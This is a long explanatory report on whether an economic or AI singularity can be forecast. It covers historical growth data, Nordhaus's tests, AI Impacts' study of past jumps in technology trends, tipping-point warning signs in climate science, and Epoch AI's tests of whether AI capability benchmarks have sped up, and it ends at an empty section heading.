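There is reason to doubt that data going back to 10,000 BC can support a forecast. The historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all used, joked about their earliest figures that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often". Other series rarely differ from theirs by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the researchers copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

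Estimates of world output are even less certain than those of population. Hardly any income figures exist for the period before 1500, so economists mostly multiply population by an income close to bare subsistence. The early part of an output series therefore largely repeats the population series and cannot confirm it.

Hanson's population estimate for about 750,000 BC also looks wrong. He took the figure, half a million, from a 1984 paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Roodman found that Weiss's own assumptions, 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, give 9.65 million. Hanson's doubling time for hunting depends on only a few such estimates, and his forecast of the next growth mode depends partly on it.

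Roodman's result is less sensitive to mistakes of this kind. When he lowered all his figures, by 63% for the oldest and about 1% for the newest, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. When he raised them in the same way, it moved to 2043. In any plausible version of the record, output grew far more slowly in ancient times than it does now, but the old figures are too sparse and rough to show how growth sped up.

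In *Additive Growth* (2023), the economist Thomas Philippon offers an account of growth with no continuous acceleration. He studied total factor productivity, the amount people produce from a given quantity of labour and capital. Economists usually assume that it grows by a constant percentage each year, but Philippon found that it grows by roughly equal amounts. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 1 a year, it grows by 1% at first but only 0.5% by the time it reaches 200. For the distant past, he found straight lines whose slope changed around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

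In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) again found strong evidence, across countries and periods, that productivity grows by equal amounts rather than by fixed percentages. Professional forecasts also fit equal amounts better. Roodman's result concerns total output, which also grows when there are more workers and machines, so both results could be right for their own data. But the productivity result weakens the view that each improvement makes the next one larger.

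The three readings give different interpretations of the last hundred years. Recent steady growth is evidence against the view that growth accelerates smoothly. If history consists of separate exponential modes, steady growth is expected between transitions and gives almost no indication of when the next one will come. In Philippon's reading, rare breaks made the yearly gains larger, but none led to runaway growth. All three readings depend on the same few major changes in human history.

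### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, worked out which changes should appear in ordinary economic statistics as a threshold approached, rather than extending a curve. He then looked for those changes in American data.

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Nordhaus pointed out that this need not speed up economic growth, because making food and most other goods takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. The effect depends on how easily firms can replace those other inputs with information capital, such as computers and software. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%.

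If the elasticity is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by spending a growing share of their money on it. Eventually information capital accounts for nearly all production, including the production of more information capital, and growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and better computers matter less and less. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 in which capital became 10% more productive every year. Growth looked modest for decades, then became extremely fast after about 70 years.

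He proposed six tests.

| Indicator | What it should do before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Be above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rise | Peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Failed |
| Capital's share of national income | Rise towards 100% | Rose by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Passed |
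| Capital relative to output | Rise faster and faster | Fell slowly | Failed |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rise towards 100% | Rose, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Passed |
| Productivity gains that official figures miss | Appear as faster growth in industries that use computers | No broad increase | Failed |

Nordhaus extended the two rising trends to see when they would reach the level at which his simulated economy grew by 20% a year. Capital's share of income would reach it around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital's share would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* counted four of the six predictions as rejected, including the one Nordhaus called ambiguous.

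Nordhaus's projected dates are less reliable than his test results. He extended the trends at their past pace, which assumes there will be no singularity, since a singularity would speed them up. His model also leaves out the feedback described in the previous section. Growth accelerates in the model because firms replace labour with information capital, while technology improves at a constant rate. The tests are better at detecting a transformation that has already reached the wider economy than at warning of one, because AI that sped up AI research inside a few companies might hardly affect these statistics until its products had spread through the economy.

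*Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), from Erik Brynjolfsson's group at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, updates Nordhaus's exercise every month. It follows twelve indicators, including versions of three of his. The group dropped the elasticity of substitution and the hidden productivity gains because it could not get regular, reliable figures. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because it was unsure whether the ratio should rise or fall. Nordhaus expected capital to rise faster than output, but the group argues that after full automation each machine would produce more and more, so the ratio would eventually fall. The failure of Nordhaus's test of this ratio, one of three tests that failed, may therefore have been weak evidence.

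The results of 1 July 2026 were:

| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; electricity generation; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of labour productivity, of total factor productivity and of energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price ends up with owners of capital |

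The group saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". An earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* had the same results, except that interest rates were neutral. In it, the economist Phil Trammell commented that there was still little sign of rapid automation in the national statistics.

For each indicator, the group estimates the level in 2010 and simulates how far it might drift from there by chance. It calls the evidence strong if the latest figure is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, and mild if it is between the 80th and the 95th. An indicator that has kept rising at its old pace since 2010 can therefore be rated strong even though its trend has not broken. This is true of both indicators rated strong, and the group describes each as continuing its historical upward trend. The group chose this method deliberately,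 because it counts a persistent trend as evidence of transformation.

Some indicators would also score well by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010 and all twelve were independent, about 0.6 would be rated strong and 1.8 mild on average. Two were actually rated strong and four mild, but several of the twelve measure software or computers, so they overlap and the difference is weaker evidence of change than it looks.

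Productivity growth is the most direct test, and economists disagree about it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Brynjolfsson saw a "productivity revival" in the United States and had found a small group of firms whose AI agents finished weeks of work in hours. But The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reported that generative AI played a part in only 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. In July the tracker run by Brynjolfsson's own lab showed no break in productivity growth. A few firms can make very large gains without moving the national average much. If AI made 2% of the economy three times as productive over four years and changed nothing else, total output would grow only about one percentage point a year faster.

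### When an accelerating trend breaks downward

Alexander Chislenko, who took part in the 1998 debate about Vinge's ideas, suspected that people tend to choose the wrong curve. He said they had watched the population explosion until it slowed, then energy use until that slowed, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He also recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be the size of a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Chislenko thought people naturally pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak, because it is the most exciting trend at the time, and all of history then looks like preparation for its explosion.

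His remark describes a selection effect. Many quantities speed up and then slow down, as knowledge does in Sandberg's model. People are most likely to notice one while it is rising fastest, just as the slowdown begins. Von Foerster's group published its forecast eight years before population growth peaked. If someone chose a quantity because its data up to the forecast fit well, that fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

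Chislenko's remark does not always hold, though. In 1998 he expected that people would soon lose interest in computing power too, but computing power has kept growing rapidly for another 28 years. The selection effect is a reason to be less confident in any fashionable curve, although it does not show when the curve will bend.

A process that drives its own acceleration can also destroy what it depends on. Roodman added natural resources to one of his simulated economies. They renewed slowly, and production used them up. At first the extra resources brought the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But as output took off, it used resources faster than they could recover and soon crashed to almost nothing. The equations had the same kind of feedback as before, with one added link. Roodman hoped that the simulation was unrealistic, partly because it did not let people change their behaviour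 when they saw trouble coming.

The slowdown in population growth was far gentler, but it also began with a change in one link, when output kept growing but people stopped turning it into larger families. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argued in *1960* that this cancelled the singularity on von Foerster's curve, because slower population growth meant fewer additional people to invent things. He added that AI might repair the link by letting people turn money into researchers without waiting for children to grow up.

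In 1960, no one could have foreseen the slowdown in world population growth from the population totals alone, because they were still accelerating. The number of children per family was a better clue. In much of Europe it had been falling since the nineteenth century as people became richer and better educated, and demographers already had a theory that other countries would follow.

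## Whether a break can be seen coming: past jumps and warning signs

To judge whether a trend will break, a forecaster can check how often similar trends have broken and whether anything measurable changed before those breaks. The research group AI Impacts has counted past breaks in technology trends. Climate scientists have done most of the work on warning signs, because parts of the climate may have tipping points.

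### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) counts past jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. It compares each new record with what the earlier trend would have given and expresses the difference in years.

Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old pace, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so this is a 95-year jump. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to clearly depart from it.

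The group found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, which Grace (2020) describes one by one in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
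| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
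| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by about 0.41 degrees a year for most of the twentieth century, and physicists thought theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 a ceramic superconducted at 35 kelvin, and in 1987 another did so at 93. At the old pace, that gain of 58 degrees would have taken about 141 years. After this jump, the record also rose faster, by about 5.7 degrees a year. AI Impacts could still fit a straight line to the later records, so the discovery did not start runaway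 growth.

Nuclear weapons were a much larger jump in explosive power by weight, but perhaps not a jump in power per dollar. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT to twice its power, and the bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also compares costs, in 2014 dollars. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. In 1946 the same energy from a nuclear bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including development. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sudden gain in explosive power per dollar.

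The first Atlantic telegraph is also in the table because of the measure chosen. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

### How selection affects the base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. This share can't be generalized to all technologies, because people who are asked for examples think of dramatic cases. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group started from about 90 suggestions. It had asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs.

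The effect can be very large. If 20 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and people suggest 12 of those 20 but only 26 of the other 980, the researchers will find jumps in 12 of 38 trends, or about 32%, although the true share is 2%. AI Impacts therefore treats its figure as a loose upper bound. The group may also have missed some jumps because it had data for only part of the history of some trends, which would make the figure too low, but this error is smaller.

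On average, a trend in the study had a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any year. That chance is low partly because many of the records include long periods in which little happened. Large robust jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. For a field that is moving quickly, this share is probably more informative than the chance per year.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. A hundred-year jump takes a quantity to twice its expected level if it normally doubles every century, but to about 10^30 times that level if it doubles every year. Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of even ten years. Chess ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, which won an image recognition contest in 2012 and made neural networks popular, was only a few years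 ahead of a very short trend. The lack of ten-year jumps is weaker evidence of smooth progress in AI than it would be in a slower field.

A jump can also disappear if researchers choose a different curve. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship the Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the growth in the size of British warships had been closer to a curve that rose to infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. The curve failed, as von Foerster's population curve later did. The Great Eastern lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

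Jumps often coincided with lasting changes of pace. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds generally, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because AI Impacts generally starts a new trend only after two fast points in a row. If the pace rises from 1 unit a year to 30 and the next record comes a year later, that record counts as a 29-year jump, although only the slope has changed.

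None of these figures is a base rate for thresholds, because a tall pyramid or long bridge does not speed up the building of the next one the way better AI might speed up AI research.

### Jumps that someone could have forecast

Some of the ten events would have surprised only people watching the wrong trend. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners, but only for hundreds of feet. Planes got faster every year without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across. When one finally could, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. A forecaster who had followed both the speed and the range of planes could have expected the jump.

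The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest plane in AI Impacts' list of earlier jumps crossed at 288 knots in 1945. The first missile with enough range therefore had to break the speed record by a huge margin, and Grace notes that anyone watching rockets improve faster than planes could have predicted this.

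AI research might change pace in a similar way if automating the last few bottleneck tasks released the gains from automating all the others at once. A forecaster would need to track the share of tasks AI can do as well as the speed of research.

Other jumps had no such trend behind them. Governments began to build a nuclear bomb soon after physicists understood that one was possible, and theory was misleading about superconductors. Brunel's ship and the Paris Gun depended on somebody deciding to build them. The German army accepted less accuracy and destructive power in order to frighten Parisians with the gun, and Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth having.

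### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Warning signs for natural tipping points are based on how a system responds to small disturbances. A ball in a steep bowl rolls back quickly after a push. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return, and once the bowl has no sides left, it does not return at all. Scientists call this slower return "critical slowing down". They cannot observe a system's stability directly, but they can measure how it recovers from disturbances.

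A simple model has the form

next value = c × current value + a random shock

where values are distances from the stable state and c is the correlation between successive values. If V is the variance (the average squared distance from the stable state) and S is the variance of the shocks, then V = c²V + S. It follows that

V = S / (1 − c²)

| Correlation c | What remains of a shock of 100 after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Variance, as a multiple of the shocks' variance |
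|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50, 25, 13 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 90, 81, 73 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 99, 98, 97 | 50.3 |

When c rises from 0.5 to 0.9, each value resembles the last more closely and the variance roughly quadruples, even though the shocks are no larger. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* explains that c approaches 1 as the system nears the tipping point. The change in c over time matters more than its level, because measurements taken close together will resemble one another in any system.

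These signs can mislead. Variance also rises if the shocks themselves get larger, so researchers usually look for a rise in the correlation too. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* notes that even a system close to a tipping point can return to its old state.

A system can also tip without slowing down first. *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a 2026 review, links slower recovery to cases where gradually changing conditions remove the stable state. The usual warning signs may not appear when a large random shock pushes a system out of a state that is still stable, or when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up.

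Warning signs preceded some past changes. Sediments studied in *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* show that Africa's once wetter climate began to flicker more than a thousand years before it turned dry, with regularly recurring extreme periods that lasted 20 to 80 years. But such signs can take a very long time to detect. In a climate model, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years' warning of a collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

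### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. A collapse would severely affect the climate around the North Atlantic. Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so they have to infer its earlier strength from sea temperatures.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used monthly temperatures from 1870 to 2020 for a region south of Greenland. They subtracted twice the average temperature change of the world's seas to remove the effect of global warming. Both the variance and the correlation between successive months had been above their earlier ranges since about 1970.

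To get a date, they assumed that the circulation was approaching a particular kind of tipping point, and that conditions had moved towards it at a constant rate since 1924. In their model, the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the square of the variance, as long as the shocks stay the same size. Small errors in the variance therefore change the date a lot. If the variance doubles in 60 years, the system has covered three-quarters of the distance and will cover the rest in 20 more. If the variance actually rose by only half, the rest will take 48 years.

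One of their two methods gave 2057 and the other 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. They acknowledged the true uncertainty was larger, because the range assumes that the model is roughly right. The date also depended on the correction for global warming. When they subtracted the world average once instead of twice, the estimate moved to 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, examined three weaknesses in such predictions: the circulation may not follow the assumed model, the temperature of one region may represent it poorly, and the older data have gaps. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and the values researchers fill in tend to be smoother than real ones, so variance can appear to rise just because the records improve.

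Using other temperature records and data sets, Ben-Yami and colleagues got dates from 2050 to 8065, even when they accepted the assumptions about the mechanism. In the final version of their paper, from August 2024, they concluded that historical data cannot give a reliable date even for a system that is approaching a tipping point. They did not deny that the circulation might collapse or that it had already become less stable. A rise in variance is much better evidence that a system is losing stability than of when it will collapse.

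Later work has looked for physical signs specific to this circulation. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) simulated a collapse and found that the statistical signs depended on which years were analysed. It proposed watching how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concluded from this measure that the circulation is on its way to tipping. In another simulation, *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) found that part of the Gulf Stream moved 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward drift since 1993 but no such jump.

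The dispute continues. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic*, which uses the shells of long-lived clams and similar animals, reports an earlier loss of stability that did not lead to a collapse of the overturning circulation. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, from June 2026, notes that researchers have found new mechanisms that should stabilise the circulation, and that none of the latest-generation climate models in the last major UN climate assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* describes the warning signs as common to many complex systems, but *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether the simulated collapses are true jumps between two stable states or only temporary responses. If they are temporary, the equation behind the 2023 dates may not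 apply.

### Whether runaway growth would give the same signs

Slower recovery shows that a stable state is weakening, but a growing technology has no stable level to return to. If a fire destroys a year of research, the next year's work starts lower, and nothing pulls the technology back to where it would have been. The correlation between successive levels is close to 1 from the start, so it cannot rise much as a threshold approaches.

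An abrupt change need not follow the pattern of natural tipping points. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability rose before market crashes but recovery did not slow down, so a forecaster who waited for both signs would have had no warning.

The pace of research may behave differently from its level. In the earlier model of partly automated research, AI adds a share g of the current pace. If each round of improvement takes some time, then

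next pace = 1 + g × current pace

A temporary boost shrinks to a fraction g of its size with each round, just as a shock shrinks to a fraction c in the climate model. After three rounds, an eighth of the boost remains if g = 0.5, and almost three-quarters remains if g = 0.9. Temporary gains would therefore last longer as g approached 1, which could be a warning sign.

Physicists used a related sign with the first nuclear reactor. Grace argued in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that when people compare AI to nuclear technology, the relevant change is how quickly a pile of uranium goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material, rather than the sudden rise in the power of bombs. Below the critical point, each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and the total settles at a level that rises as the pile grows. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in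 Chicago measured that level as they added layers, and worked out in advance roughly which layer would make the reaction sustain itself. The reaction was capable of runaway growth, but they could predict the threshold because they could measure the feedback.

Forecasting AI is harder because AI companies keep changing their models, staff and chips, whereas Fermi's group could stop after each layer and measure again. Someone who measured the pace of AI research every three months for five years would have only 20 measurements. If they found a correlation of 0.5 between successive values, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Statistical tests on AI benchmarks mostly look for a change of pace that has already begun, which takes less data than predicting one.

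A break may also come too fast for any warning. In a talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which would take years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come "without obvious precursors". He compared the signs before a hard takeoff to those before an avalanche or an earthquake. On that view, an absence of warning signs is only weak evidence that a hard takeoff is not near.

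### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge nevertheless proposed symptoms of an approaching singularity that people could observe without a long series of measurements. He listed several in his 1993 essay and added others in his 1998 replies to Hanson's commentators. The table compares them with evidence from 2026, most of which earlier sections describe.

| Symptom | Proposed | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over higher and higher-level jobs | 1993 | Present in AI companies such as Anthropic, where AI does a growing share of the research with only high-level supervision |
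| Radical ideas spread faster and soon become commonplace | 1993 | Plausible but hard to measure; the heads of large AI companies now say that the singularity has begun |
| Persistent technological unemployment | 1993 and 1998 | Not established; the Stanford tracker found no decisive evidence of an economic transformation in July |
| The best research groups have no crippling shortage of skilled people | 1998 | Partly present; AI can do some of the work, but people still direct it |
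| Engineers build large systems by unpredictable, almost biological methods | 1998 | Present; developers train neural networks instead of writing out their rules |

Vinge counted unemployment as a warning sign only if it was lasting and jobs were not just moving to new sectors. The Stanford tracker is indirect evidence, because it follows output, investment and income shares rather than unemployment. Even a direct measure could not yet show whether Vinge's conditions are met, since it takes years to establish that people who lost their jobs to AI are not finding other work.

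He called the use of biological methods "a striking and important symptom" and expected the most powerful systems to use them within ten or fifteen years. He was right about the direction, but such systems took somewhat longer to become the most capable in general use. The symptom is also weak evidence of a threshold. Developers would train neural networks whether the feedback strength was 0.8 or 1.2, because training works better than writing rules by hand.

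Vinge also described what people should see if no singularity was coming. In 1993 he thought that computer hardware might level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of better machines. That did not happen. In 1998 he suggested another barrier, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each tenfold increase in computing power would then add the same amount of effectiveness. Naam similarly found that gains on hard problems often rise with the logarithm of the number of AI agents, although his finding concerns adding agents rather than improving them. In a 2005 talk, Vinge added that without a singularity, demand for hardware would fall behind its growth. AI companies in 2026 have the opposite problem, a shortage of chips.

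The supply of researchers is the symptom most closely connected to the feedback that could cause a threshold. But a company with all the researchers it wanted could still run short of chips for experiments, so ending the researcher shortage would not be enough to start runaway growth.

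## Testing whether AI progress has changed pace

Researchers measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A single benchmark is a poor way to track a trend, because the best models soon solve nearly all its problems and their scores stop rising. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. Testing whether progress has changed pace therefore requires a measure that covers several years.

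### Two measures that cover several years

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one score. A model does not have to take every test, because the index allows for how hard each one is, much as an exam board can compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by the research group that publishes the index, uses this formula for a similar index of mathematics:

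chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and over 99% at five. At that point the question no longer helps to compare models, but harder questions on the same scale still do. Each unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, so linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the odds, as with chess ratings.

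The main index's scale is set by fixing the scores of two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150.

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives time horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), five minutes for an early GPT-4 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). Analysts usually plot the logarithm of the time horizon, so that a constant doubling time gives a straight line.

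### A search for one bend

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, looked for a single bend in the index, using the 17 models that set new records between December 2021 and December 2025. The researchers fitted two straight lines that met at a single date, and tried 5,000 possible dates. The lines fit best when they met at 8 April 2024, with the pace rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. METR's series showed a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in October 2024.

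The size and date of the change were both uncertain. When the researchers drew new samples from their data and fitted the lines again, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Two lines scored better than one in 80–90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the researchers penalised the extra parameters.

But choosing the best of 5,000 dates for the bend will improve the fit to some degree in almost any noisy series. The two lines also had to meet, so the method could find a change in slope but not a sudden jump in level. The researchers had not yet compared the bent line with a smoothly accelerating curve.

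### Eight curves and a forecasting test

The April 2026 study made that comparison on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the index of mathematics, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as the number of years since its first data point.

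| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Differs between the two kinds, with a possible level jump |
| Line with an optional bend | One or two straight pieces | Changes at most once |
| Line with a logarithm | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
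| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, began with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024.

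A curve with more adjustable numbers tends to fit past data better, whether or not it is right. A quadratic can never fit worse than a straight line, because it becomes one when the coefficient of its squared term is 0. The researchers therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted data left out of the fit. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. They then added the next model to the fit and compared again, repeating this through the series.

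Epoch AI combined the misses by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This method gives large misses more weight, so misses of 1, 2 and 4 points give an error of about 2.6, compared with a plain average of 2.3. Epoch AI calculated this error over several periods but decided beforehand to rely mainly on the six months after each cut-off. A much shorter period would hardly have tested the forecasts, and a longer one would have left too little data.

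A single unusual AI model could still change which curve ranked first. The researchers therefore repeated the ranking, each time leaving out one observation or one stretch of days, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these repeats. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in values between releases so that a month with many releases would not look like faster progress. Their main conclusions held in all four.

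### Three measures sped up and one did not

Progress clearly sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across all three, separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that scores on its main index rose 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models also started about 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a jump equal to roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

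A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. AI companies have not concentrated on training models for such conditions. But only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

The three measures that sped up each jumped in level and changed slope, but the results do not show runaway growth. If the time horizon follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale both before and after the break, its doubling time shortened once and then stayed constant.

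Several changes in how companies build models could explain a single break. Within a few months, companies began using more computing power while models answered, having models write out their reasoning, and relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards good results during training. The study could not separate the effects of these changes because they came so close together.

Separating reasoning models from other models also benefits from hindsight. By 2026 reasoning models had clearly done well, but a forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for them because no company had released such a model.

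### Why several accelerating curves fit about equally well

Several of the other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Suppose, for example, that an index gains 7 points a year for two years and then 14 a year. A quadratic and a hyperbola can both pass close to these points, even though the hyperbola becomes infinite in year 9.

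| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line with one bend | 0 | 7 | 14 | 28 | 42 | 49 | 70 | 98 |
| Quadratic: 0.2 + 4.5t + 1.5t² | 0 | 6 | 15 | 27 | 42 | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Hyperbola: 472.5/(9 − t) − 52.5 | 0 | 7 | 15 | 26 | 42 | 53 | 105 | 420 |

If the data end in year 4, both curves stay within 2 points of the bent line. Real scores are uncertain by more than that. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model from April 2026, runs from 159.0 to 164.9.

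Six months after the data end, the three forecasts are within 4 points of each other. By year 8, the hyperbola is more than four times as high as the bent line. A six-month test can therefore show that the old straight line no longer fits, but it can't reliably distinguish a single change of slope from the start of runaway growth.

### How long a faster pace stays hidden

Even a large change of pace is hard to see at first. If an index that rises 14 points a year doubles its pace, it will be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months.

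Epoch AI's September update lets us judge how noticeable that would be. It extends the line for reasoning models to January 2027 and gives a range that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. The last record in the data was set on 9 June 2026. The table shows what would have happened if the pace had doubled on that day.

| Date in 2026 | Lead over the old trend | Distance from the trend to the top of the range |
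|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 1.2 points | 5.2 points |
| 9 September | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 9 November | 5.8 points | 6.0 points |
| 9 December | 7.0 points | 6.2 points |

A doubled pace would have stayed inside the range for about five months. Real data are also less regular than this, because the index rises only when a company releases a better model. The update counts 13 record-setting reasoning models in 21 months, so three months usually bring only one or two new points.

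A forecaster who concludes that the pace has changed at the first score above the range will sometimes be wrong. Even if the pace hasn't changed, each new record has a 5% chance of exceeding the range. With seven records a year and independent misses, at least one record would exceed it in about 30% of years.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

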